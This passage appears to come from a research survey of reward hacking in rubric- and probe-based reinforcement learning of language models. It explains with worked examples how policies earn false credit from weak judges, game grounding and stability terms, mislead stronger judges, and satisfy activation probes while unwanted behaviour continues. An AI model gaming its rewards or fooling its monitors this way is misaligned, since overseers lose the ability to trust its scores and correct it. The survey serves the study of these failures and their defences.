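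The formula also gives the KL penalty for each way of earning B. A policy that produces only responses with some property must incur a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the property's probability under the starting policy. The penalty is 3.9 for honest B and 1.7 for faked B. The credit for B is log 20, or 3.0, in the same units, so it exceeds the penalty for faking but not the penalty for honesty. If the judge had never given false credit for B, the ideal policy would have met it honestly in 29% of responses instead of 8%. False credit thus wastes reward and also displaces much of the real improvement that the criterion could have produced.

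Criterion A is easier to satisfy than B, but the policy already satisfies it most of the time and has little left to gain from it. With a factor of 20, the largest rise is in a criterion that the judge marks as met about 18% of the time at the start, close to B's 20%. So a component that almost every response already satisfies is a poor target for exploitation.

Now suppose that the two criteria form a group that earns their combined weight only if the judge credits both. This increases the reward for faking B, because a response that skips B no longer earns the weight for A. The share of responses that earn credit for A but skip B falls from 17% under the sum to 1% under the group rule. The judge now credits B in 99% of responses, but nine-tenths of that credit is still false, so the share of all responses that fake B rises from 75% to 89%.

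The example keeps the mix of honest and false credit within each criterion fixed. In a real run, a policy might find new ways to fake B that the starting model almost never used, or it might learn to meet B properly. Yang and colleagues track an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. *MetaRubric* (2026) tracks a similar quantity called Vacuous Credit.

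### Which component moves first

The formula describes the end of training. Many rubric runs use no KL penalty, which corresponds to a τ near zero, where the ideal policy earns full credit on everything it can. Real runs stop long before reaching that policy, so the order in which components improve matters.

GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in its samples. With eight responses per prompt, 85% of the groups in the example contain no response that genuinely meets B, so only fakes can earn credit for B in those groups. The judge credits at least one response with B in 83% of groups.

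GRPO also gives more weight to components whose scores vary most. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that this bias makes the algorithm prone to reward hacking when there are several objectives. A yes-or-no component has variance w²·p(1 − p), which is largest when the judge credits half the responses and close to zero when it credits nearly all or nearly none. By the end of the example, B accounts for about 94% of the variance in reward, so the policy gets almost all its feedback from a criterion that the judge mostly gets wrong.

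*MO-GRPO* reweights components by their variance so that each has equal influence, and it reports better results in translation and instruction following. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each component separately before applying the weights. Neither method detects whether a component's scores are wrong. When components have equal influence, one that varies only because its judge is noisy counts as much as a sound one. This resembles the problem Fan and colleagues found when they rescaled criteria to the same gain. Verma's book on training failures, the source of one of the cases below, has a chapter describing per-component normalization as a failed idea.

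Giving the important component a larger weight may not solve the problem. *GDPO* reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes it whatever the weights are. A toy problem in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests why fixed weights can fail. One option does better on the main component and another does better on an auxiliary component. When the first option's average lead on the main component was 0.9 times the second's lead on the auxiliary one, the policy chose correctly once the main weight was about 1.1 times the auxiliary weight. When that ratio was only 0.3, the main weight had to be about 3.9 times the auxiliary weight. The harder it is to gain on the main component, the more weight it needs, and a designer has to choose the weight before knowing how hard that will be.

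*GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding other components to a reward for correctness can give a correct answer a negative advantage. Training then makes that answer less likely.

### Scores without a ceiling

A yes-or-no verdict limits how much a component can add to the reward. Labelled heads, sparse features and simple measures such as word count have no built-in limit, and their errors can be much larger than any in the test data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects against such errors depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare.

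A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores.

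Suppose, for illustration, that the reference policy scores above x with probability 1/x³. A trained policy that puts 1% of its probability on scores above 1,000 adds at least 10 points to its average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead puts 0.01% on scores above 100,000, it still adds at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.002. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−x), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 no matter how extreme the scores are. The KL penalty works in the exponential case because extreme scores are so rare that making them more likely greatly increases the divergence.

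If true quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a high average reward can come entirely from error. The policy's reward can then grow without limit while its answers are no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The claim that policies exploit the weakest component is most literally true when the component scores are heavy-tailed. If two independent heavy-tailed scores have a very large sum, the most likely cause is a single extreme value, whereas with light-tailed scores both are often fairly large. So when a policy finds a very high total in a sum of heavy-tailed components, usually one component is far out of range and the others are near their ordinary values.

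The evidence that real reward models behave this way is weak. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one, on random tokens, was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that scored highly on the larger model. If a policy produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and it would gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and these were conventional reward models, so the tails of readable components remain largely unmeasured.

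Even when the error has light tails, Kwa and colleagues can guarantee rising quality only if the error is also independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't independent. An error that averages zero at every level of quality can still do damage if it varies more among mediocre answers, because selecting for high reward then favors mediocre answers with large positive errors. They suspect that this dependence explains the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found.

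Rubrics cap the score by design, which rules out heavy tails, but for some tasks a cap would distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

### Editing answers before any training

The arguments so far depend on how easy each component is to satisfy or fake, and a developer can measure some of this before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and rescored them. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. The additive column uses the ordinary weighted sum, and the last column applies a conjunctive rule to groups of the same criteria.

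| Edit to the answer | Additive reward | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysis | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the additive reward, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7). Deleting the most important advice lowers it by 0.9 points, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. If the two effects add, an answer that omits that advice and names one more item scores 6.4 points higher. Adding a needless and risky test does not lower the score because no criterion forbids it.

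The paper's explanation is that, under a weighted sum, a criterion adds the same amount to the score however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated may earn the same reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder is very easy to produce. The researchers describe this as an argument about the objective rather than a proof about what training will do.

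Grouping the criteria removes the reward for naming an item, but it does not make the key advice more valuable. The advice now affects the score only when the answer meets every other criterion in its group. If a group has eight equally weighted criteria and an answer meets each of the other seven 60% of the time, independently, then deleting the advice lowers the score, on average, by less than a quarter as much as it would under the sum. So grouping does little to reward a weak model for getting the decision right until its answers meet nearly all the other criteria in the group.

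The same edits had different effects in other domains. The researchers repeated the naming edit on 300 prompts each in dialogue, writing and science, and added another edit that inserts correct, relevant material nobody asked for into the answer. They also trained a policy in each domain and scored its appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether it answers the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material.

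| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Medicine has the highest reward for naming and the largest fall in appropriateness, as the argument predicts. Naming doesn't work in science, where a typical criterion requires a derivation, such as a threshold energy from a conservation law. There, 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged, compared with 37 in medicine. The science policy could still earn points by adding substance, and its appropriateness fell more than in dialogue, where naming did earn some reward.

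How much a rubric rewards hollow additions identifies the worst domain but doesn't rank the other three. Science rubrics also have about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others have roughly 27 to 32 positive ones. The paper's four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the number and weighting of the rubric's criteria. The test is still useful because it takes few resources and gives a prediction that training can prove wrong.

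### A search agent with five separate payments

Training runs outside these rubrics show the same tendency. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. A reward for correct answers alone had left it guessing from memory, so Verma added terms for behavior. The new reward had five parts:

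- correctness, measured by the overlap between the answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1;
- grounding, measured by the overlap between the answer and the passages the agent had retrieved;
- a penalty for using many tool calls;
- a penalty for repeating similar searches;
- a penalty for malformed tool calls.

The total reward was a weighted sum, so the agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid all three penalties even when its answer was wrong.

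At step 500, accuracy on held-out questions averaged 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong answers that the length limit cut off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the log for step 1,000 shows about one search per question. Searching once fits the reward better, because it avoids the penalties for cost and repetition, and an answer copied from the results can score well on grounding whether it is right or wrong. Anyone reading the breakdown at that point would have seen an efficient agent that relied on its sources.

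Verma's repair makes the behavioral terms depend on correctness. With F for the correctness score,

R = F + F·σ(F) · (grounding reward − penalties).

The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a correct one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. *GDPO* describes a similar remedy, in which an easier reward counts only after a harder one has passed a threshold, and finds that the weights then reflect the designer's priorities more faithfully. Verma's version also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so such an answer gets the same score after ten wasted searches as after one. It also needs an agent that is right often enough to get some reward, because the behavioral terms have no effect when F is zero.

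In a later ablation by Verma, the agent trained without the correctness gate did worse but did not collapse, so rewarding the other components regardless of correctness can't fully explain the collapse. An agent trained on correctness alone did collapse, after spamming tool calls. Verma thinks having several components let learning continue when one score stopped varying, because the others still gave training a useful direction. The tests that remove individual components are unfinished, and two evaluations of the final agent, with 500 questions per dataset, measured its accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%. The case clearly shows that reward and accuracy can diverge, but it is much weaker evidence about which component was responsible.

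### A crystal generator and a series of repairs

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) provide a better documented case from materials science in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. Their policy generates crystal structures, and they trained it with GRPO to propose new compounds that might be stable. The reward combined named terms for stability, novelty and variety. Stability is defined physically, using a lower boundary on energy called the convex hull, which is set by known phases of the same elements. A material above the hull tends to break down into those phases, so the closer a structure is to the hull, the more stable it should be.

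The policy exploited the stability term in three successive ways:

1. The first version had no limit, so a structure earned more the further it fell below the hull. The policy moved to a narrow family of lithium-oxygen compositions that the energy model placed far below the hull. The energies were errors of the model, made worse by a shortage of known phases for comparison. The researchers capped the reward at the hull.
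2. The policy then moved to combinations of elements with few known phases. Getting close to the hull is easy there because the structure has little to compete with. The researchers stopped scoring any structure with fewer than 12 known phases near its hull, so that it had no effect on training.
3. An unscored structure could never lose points, while below-average structures elsewhere did. The policy drifted towards the unscored region, whose share of its output rose from 19% to 58%. Almost all of the increase came from single elements, such as ordinary magnesium atoms packed in a different pattern. The researchers gave every single-element structure the lowest reward.

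The first exploit used a score with no upper limit, the second used false credit, and the third used an easy way to avoid losing points. Each repair worked as intended, but the policy then exploited the next weakest component. The benchmark had the same gap as the reward. It counted repacked metals as stable, unique and novel materials, and these structures made up 53.5% of the apparent discoveries before the last repair.

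With all the guards in place, the exploit didn't return in any of three training runs with different random seeds. The share of structures that the benchmark counted as nearly stable, unique and novel rose from 13.4% to 45.5%, and 0.4% of these were single elements. The researchers used quantum-mechanical calculations that no reward had included to check 67 claims of near-stability from across the project, and confirmed 63. So a series of repairs can produce a reward that a policy learns to increase without exploiting it, at least for the length of these runs.

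The result still has limits. The share of generated structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. Eight out of 2,500 structures met the stricter standard of full stability before training, and seven did after. Sparse comparisons also remain a problem for 23.5% of the final discoveries, which had fewer than 12 known phases available for comparison. That share was about the same before training.

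Readable terms helped the researchers here because they could trace each failure to the stability score and change only that. But they recognized the failures by looking at the chemistry, since the stability score looked excellent each time.

### Hard components improve too

If "weakest" means whichever component the policy ended up exploiting, no experiment could count against the claim. To test it, someone must measure beforehand how hard each component's score is to raise, how often it gives false credit, or how high it can go, and then predict where the gains will come from. When tested this way, the strong version of the claim, that the policy takes the easy points and neglects everything else, fails in several cases.

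It fails even in the worked example, where honest success on B rises from 2% to 8%. It also failed in practice when Hamidieh and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for short reasoning. Short reasoning is the easier of the two to achieve, and increasing the weight on it made the reasoning much shorter, but the calls stayed about as accurate. The easy component did no visible harm because the policy could earn that reward without giving up the harder one.

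Rubric training also improved some abilities that no rubric scored. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with fixed answers. Training on the additive reward raised the average score from 41.1 to 44.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's results varied a lot across its three runs, one of which ended below the starting score. Still, a policy that had learned only to mention the right terms would not be expected to improve on this test.

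The same science policies became less focused. When two judge models compared answers without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length. Whether a policy has exploited a component can therefore depend on how much the reader values what the component measures.

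Writing is the clearest exception. Its rubric rewards unrequested material about as much as the dialogue rubric does, and it combines scores using the same weighted sum. Yet appropriateness rose by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained policy in at least 98% of the pairs they decided. The researchers suggest that writing policies might work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Their follow-up test offers little support for this, because placement barely mattered once they had roughly matched the amount of material, and they leave the improvement unexplained. One possibility is that extra detail often improves a story or an essay but gets in the way when someone needs urgent help, such as an ambulance.

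## Whether judged criteria keep their meaning during training

A rubric criterion passes the tracking test if the judge still gives the verdict "met" mainly to answers that meet the requirement after the policy has trained for hundreds of steps to earn that verdict. The worked example with two criteria showed that false credit can grow during training even if the judge never changes. Two teams measured false credit in 2026 by having stronger judges regrade the policy's answers against the same criteria.

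### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. They ran the training twice in each domain and changed only the judge, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Every 25 steps, their panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per domain.

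A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits).

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1. If all three panel models reject only the criterion with weight 3, the rate is 3/6, or 50%. If any panel model accepts that criterion, the rate is zero.

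| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (%) | False credit before training (% of all criteria) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

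In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the judge's score rose sharply throughout, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then leveled off. By the end of the run, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved, according to the panel.

The 10.3% false credit before training is a share of all criteria, most of which the untrained model failed, so it understates how often a credit was false. The model met about 29% of the medical rubric weight. GPT-4o-mini would therefore have credited about 33 criteria in every 100, roughly 10 of them wrongly, which means nearly a third of its credits were false before training. The same rough calculation gives about 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. So new credits during training were false about as often as the old ones with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, and about twice as often as the old ones with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge.

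Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These larger policies earned more credit from the panel, but the undeserved share of their new credits grew at a comparable pace.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, provided an outside check, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On its scale from 0 to 1, the weak-judge run rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-judge run reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Training with even the weak judge improved the policy on this benchmark, so a good part of what that judge rewarded was real improvement.

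Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from how the rate is defined. Once the policy has learned to genuinely meet the easier criteria, they can no longer be newly credited, and the remaining criteria are harder to meet and more likely to be credited by mistake. A criterion also counts as newly credited each time the judge accepts it after rejecting it. Late in training, when few verdicts change permanently, such borderline cases could make up much of the total. The rate shows how far to trust the latest gains, but it doesn't measure the share of all credit that is false. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting, so the differences between runs are partly due to chance.

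### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these explanations into three kinds of error, and a smaller model sorted the cases into these kinds.

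One of their medical criteria shows the differences. It requires the answer to state that blood plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are invented.

| Kind of error | Share of cases (%) | An answer that could wrongly earn the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0 | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
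| Implicit content taken as explicit | 34.6 | Says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and leaves the judge to supply the cause |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4 | Says that the amount of blood in the body increases during pregnancy |

The most common specific error was a missing conjunct, as in the warfarin example, which accounted for 32.9% of all cases. Broad topical matches made up another 21.1%. In 16.6% of cases, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason or qualification. Mahmoud and colleagues classified these as implicit content, but many could also count as partly met criteria, so the exact split depends on how the sorting model separated the two categories.

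GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges. The mix also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Training made the errors more common but didn't produce a new kind. A verdict of "met" increasingly means that the answer mentions something close to the criterion, and a person reading the rubric can't notice the change because the verdict still concerns the right topic.

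Because of this stability, a developer who carefully grades the untrained model's answers can learn which kinds of error to expect later, though not how common they will become. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might prevent many cases where a judge overlooks an unmet part of a criterion, but it probably wouldn't eliminate partial credit. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared judges with human labels on research reports and transcripts of coding agents. They had already discarded criteria that combined several independent conditions, yet crediting fragmentary evidence was still one of the two main errors they found in frontier judges. The other was demanding something that the criterion did not require.

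The policy's behavior may change more than the stable mix of judges' mistakes suggests, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out all content and describe only the logical structure of each failure. If a policy began to fill its answers with headings that name the right topics, each wrong credit would still appear as a topical match. Something like this happened in the other team's runs.

### A falling gold score

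Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as a baseline for rubric dropout, a method that leaves out random criteria at each step. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on prompts outside the training set. The team calls GPT-4o-mini's score the proxy score and Claude Sonnet 4.6's the gold score.

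The medical test used HealthBench-Hard, a difficult 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench. In the run mentioned in the background section, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell from a peak of 31.2% near step 240 while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, on 368 questions from the ResearchQA benchmark, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46% at step 600.

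The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that only the training judge accepts. It covers every credit at a checkpoint, whereas the exploitation rate covers only new credits. The table gives results for the baseline runs, with averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain | Policy size | Peak gold score (%) | Average gold score, late in training (%) | Overclaim fraction, late in training (%) |
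|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 47.1 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 57.6 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.3 |

At step 600, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, judged that the largest policy met 87.7% of the positively weighted medical criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, disagreed on nearly half of those, and on about the same proportion of the science criteria that GPT-4o-mini had marked as met. The opposite error, where GPT-4o-mini rejected something that Sonnet accepted, affected 2.5% of the medical criteria and 0.1% of the science criteria.

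None of the test criteria appeared in the rubrics used to train on these domains, so the policy must have learned general habits that earn false credit even on new rubrics. Yang and colleagues describe late answers made up largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer hit the length limit. The collapse there was therefore partly due to filler that a human reader would have noticed immediately, but GPT-4o-mini still accepted 89.5% of the criteria.

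The two projects aren't fully independent, because both come mainly from the data company Scale AI and use rubrics from the same collection with the same weak judge. But they use different policies and reference judges, so a quirk of one model is less likely to explain both results.

### Why a constant bias can't explain the divergence

Yang and colleagues argue that the gap between the two judges' curves could not have widened just because the stronger judge is stricter by a constant amount. Suppose each judge's score is true quality plus a bias, b for the training judge and g for the gold judge. The gap is then the average of b − g over the answers that the policy currently writes. If b and g were the same for every answer, the gap would never change. In medicine it grew by 15 points, so at least one judge's bias must depend on the answer.

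A judge can make such errors while applying the same preference at every step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a clean judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or open self-praise. The bonus was large, since they counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

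Hacking began after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers at the start of training. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers it appears in. A preference for such a feature would also be hard to detect on fixed answers, where most of the extra points go to answers that deserve a high score anyway.

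The gold judge could have a similar bias. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked down long, formulaic answers regardless of their content, the gold score would fall as the policy's style changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out. They cite the one-sided errors, but a gold judge that scored the new style too low would produce the same pattern. Their description of the answers is better evidence that the decline is real, since a placeholder list doesn't contain the content that a criterion requires. Mahmoud and colleagues' results also support this, because they saw a decline on HealthBench, though a smaller one, with a grader from a different company, GPT-4.1.

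### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, both scored about 80 on the 100-point measure of agreement with human experts. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits in the strong-judge runs, but some of these rejections may be ordinary disagreements between equally good judges, so they are weak evidence of hacking.

The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, about 4 to 6 points behind the strong one. But by the end of training, its exploitation rate in medicine was more than three times the strong judge's. The experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models that were not trained against any of these judges. On such answers, the two training judges look nearly interchangeable, and a developer might reasonably have chosen the cheaper one.

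Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they excuse a credit if even one panel judge accepts it. That is right if the panel's unanimous rejections are nearly always correct, and the evidence that they are is fairly good on yes-or-no criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that when four judges agreed on whether an answer met a criterion, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time. When the judges disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of close relatives of the three panel models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts, so all three would rarely make the same mistake.

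Results on graded scales are less reassuring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that, across seven sets of human ratings, model judges agreed with one another more than with the people. In six of the seven sets, every language-model judge gave lower ratings on average than the people did. If the panel is similarly severe, requiring unanimity won't correct for it. Some of the credits the panel rejects would then be deserved, and the rates would no longer be strict lower bounds. The yes-or-no results are closer to what the panel does, but none of these comparisons used answers from a policy trained against a judge. To settle the matter, human experts would need to grade a sample of answers from late in training, and neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report doing so.

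However, strictness shared by the panel's members could not easily explain the difference between the weak and strong judges. The same panel graded all four runs, and its objections grew only in the two that used GPT-4o-mini.

### What a stronger judge buys

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was the most effective protection against false credit in these experiments, but it doesn't ensure better answers overall, because graders shown no rubric still preferred the untrained model. A judge's strength also depends on the task, so one that is safe to train against in medicine may be weak on agent tasks. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was only 2.5 points less accurate than GPT-5.4 on research reports but 12.3 points less accurate on the much longer coding transcripts.

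The grading format can also affect a judge's verdicts. Both Scale AI teams had the judge grade the whole rubric in one call, and the medical rubrics in Yang and colleagues' runs average about 30 criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that this format made a 3-billion-parameter judge accept more criteria, especially those near the start and middle of the list, but affected a 20-billion-parameter judge much less. Some of the false credit from GPT-4o-mini could come from the format, though Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading medical criteria one at a time shifted agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

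More accurate verdicts don't always produce better policies. When Zhang and colleagues had the larger judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies trained on those ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties among the answers to a prompt, so more groups provide a training signal for GRPO.

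Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied the judge more systematically. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, and then trained policies against them. These judges gave one overall score, so the experiment can't show what happens to individual criteria. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked its reward. Larger judges only delayed this and allowed a higher peak. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policies still hacked the reward.

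The gold score kept rising with judges that reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the highest-scoring policy and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge. Its answers also misled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. A rising gold score can therefore also be a sign of hacking, even when the gold judge is not directly used to train the policy.

This leaves two explanations for the flat exploitation rate under Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge: the judge resisted exploitation, or the policy began to earn undeserved credit from the panel as well. The steady HealthBench score favors the first explanation, but GPT-4.1 graded that benchmark. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, gold scores began to rise sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main policies for around 475. Training steps aren't directly comparable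 between the two projects, but a flat rate over around 475 steps is limited evidence about whether a strong judge's verdicts would keep their meaning in a much longer run.

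## Whether concept scores read from activations keep their meaning

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, recorded while the model reads an answer, to estimate whether a concept such as falsehood is present. Probes score answers more directly than judge models do and take much less compute, but their scores can lose their meaning during training in two ways.

One of these also affects judges: the policy may learn to write text that misleads the probe. The other arises when the probe reads the policy's own activations. Training changes the policy's weights, and therefore also the activations that a given answer produces. Let h₀(x, y) be the starting model's activations on prompt x and answer y, h_θ(x, y) the activations of the policy with its current weights θ, and g the probe. The reward can then take two forms:

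- frozen reader: R = g(h₀(x, y))
- moving reader: R = g(h_θ(x, y))

If the reader changes during training, the same answer may score 0.3 at the start and 0.8 at step 300. Freezing the reader keeps each answer's score fixed, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write tasks for other models, uses a frozen reader for this reason. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained directly against a fixed probe on their own activations can learn to satisfy the probe while the unwanted behavior continues.

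Freezing the reader does not protect its scores from misleading text. If a polite sign-off activates SARM's "ethical considerations" feature, it will also do so in a frozen network.

### A reward for repairing false claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most detailed test of a frozen reader. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to repair its own hallucinations, or false claims stated as fact. Its long factual answers contain about 65 checkable claims each, so a judge that looks up every claim is expensive. The researchers estimated that such a judge would have cost at least $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for probes.

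They first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, to label about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and to grade Gemma's attempts to repair the false ones. They then trained four probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. Each round of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. The policy writes long answers to factual questions.
2. The frozen starting model reads the answers. One probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. Claims with a probability of at least 0.7 count as doubtful.
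3. In a separate context, the policy decides whether to maintain, correct or retract each doubtful claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. The frozen model reads the continuation. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring continuations more likely.

Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the frozen Gemma model provides in text. In practice, these ratings work as pass/fail checks. An illegible continuation gets −0.2 and an irrelevant or vague one gets 0, so a high probe score can't offset either failure, as it might if the scores were added. A continuation that passes gets its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

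Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers multiplied scores for retractions by 0.65 and added an adjustable penalty to keep retractions near 40% of repairs. By step 60, the policy properly retracted 50% of correctly flagged claims, up from 13%, but corrected only 3%, down from 4%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%, probably because of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy might have continued to rely on retractions.

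### Fewer false claims

After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, according to Gemini. This used the best of 32 attempted repairs for each doubtful claim. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the policy, which made fewer false claims even without repairs.
- 35 points came from inserting repairs into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
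- 13 points came from the repairs themselves, after subtracting the harm they did to true claims.

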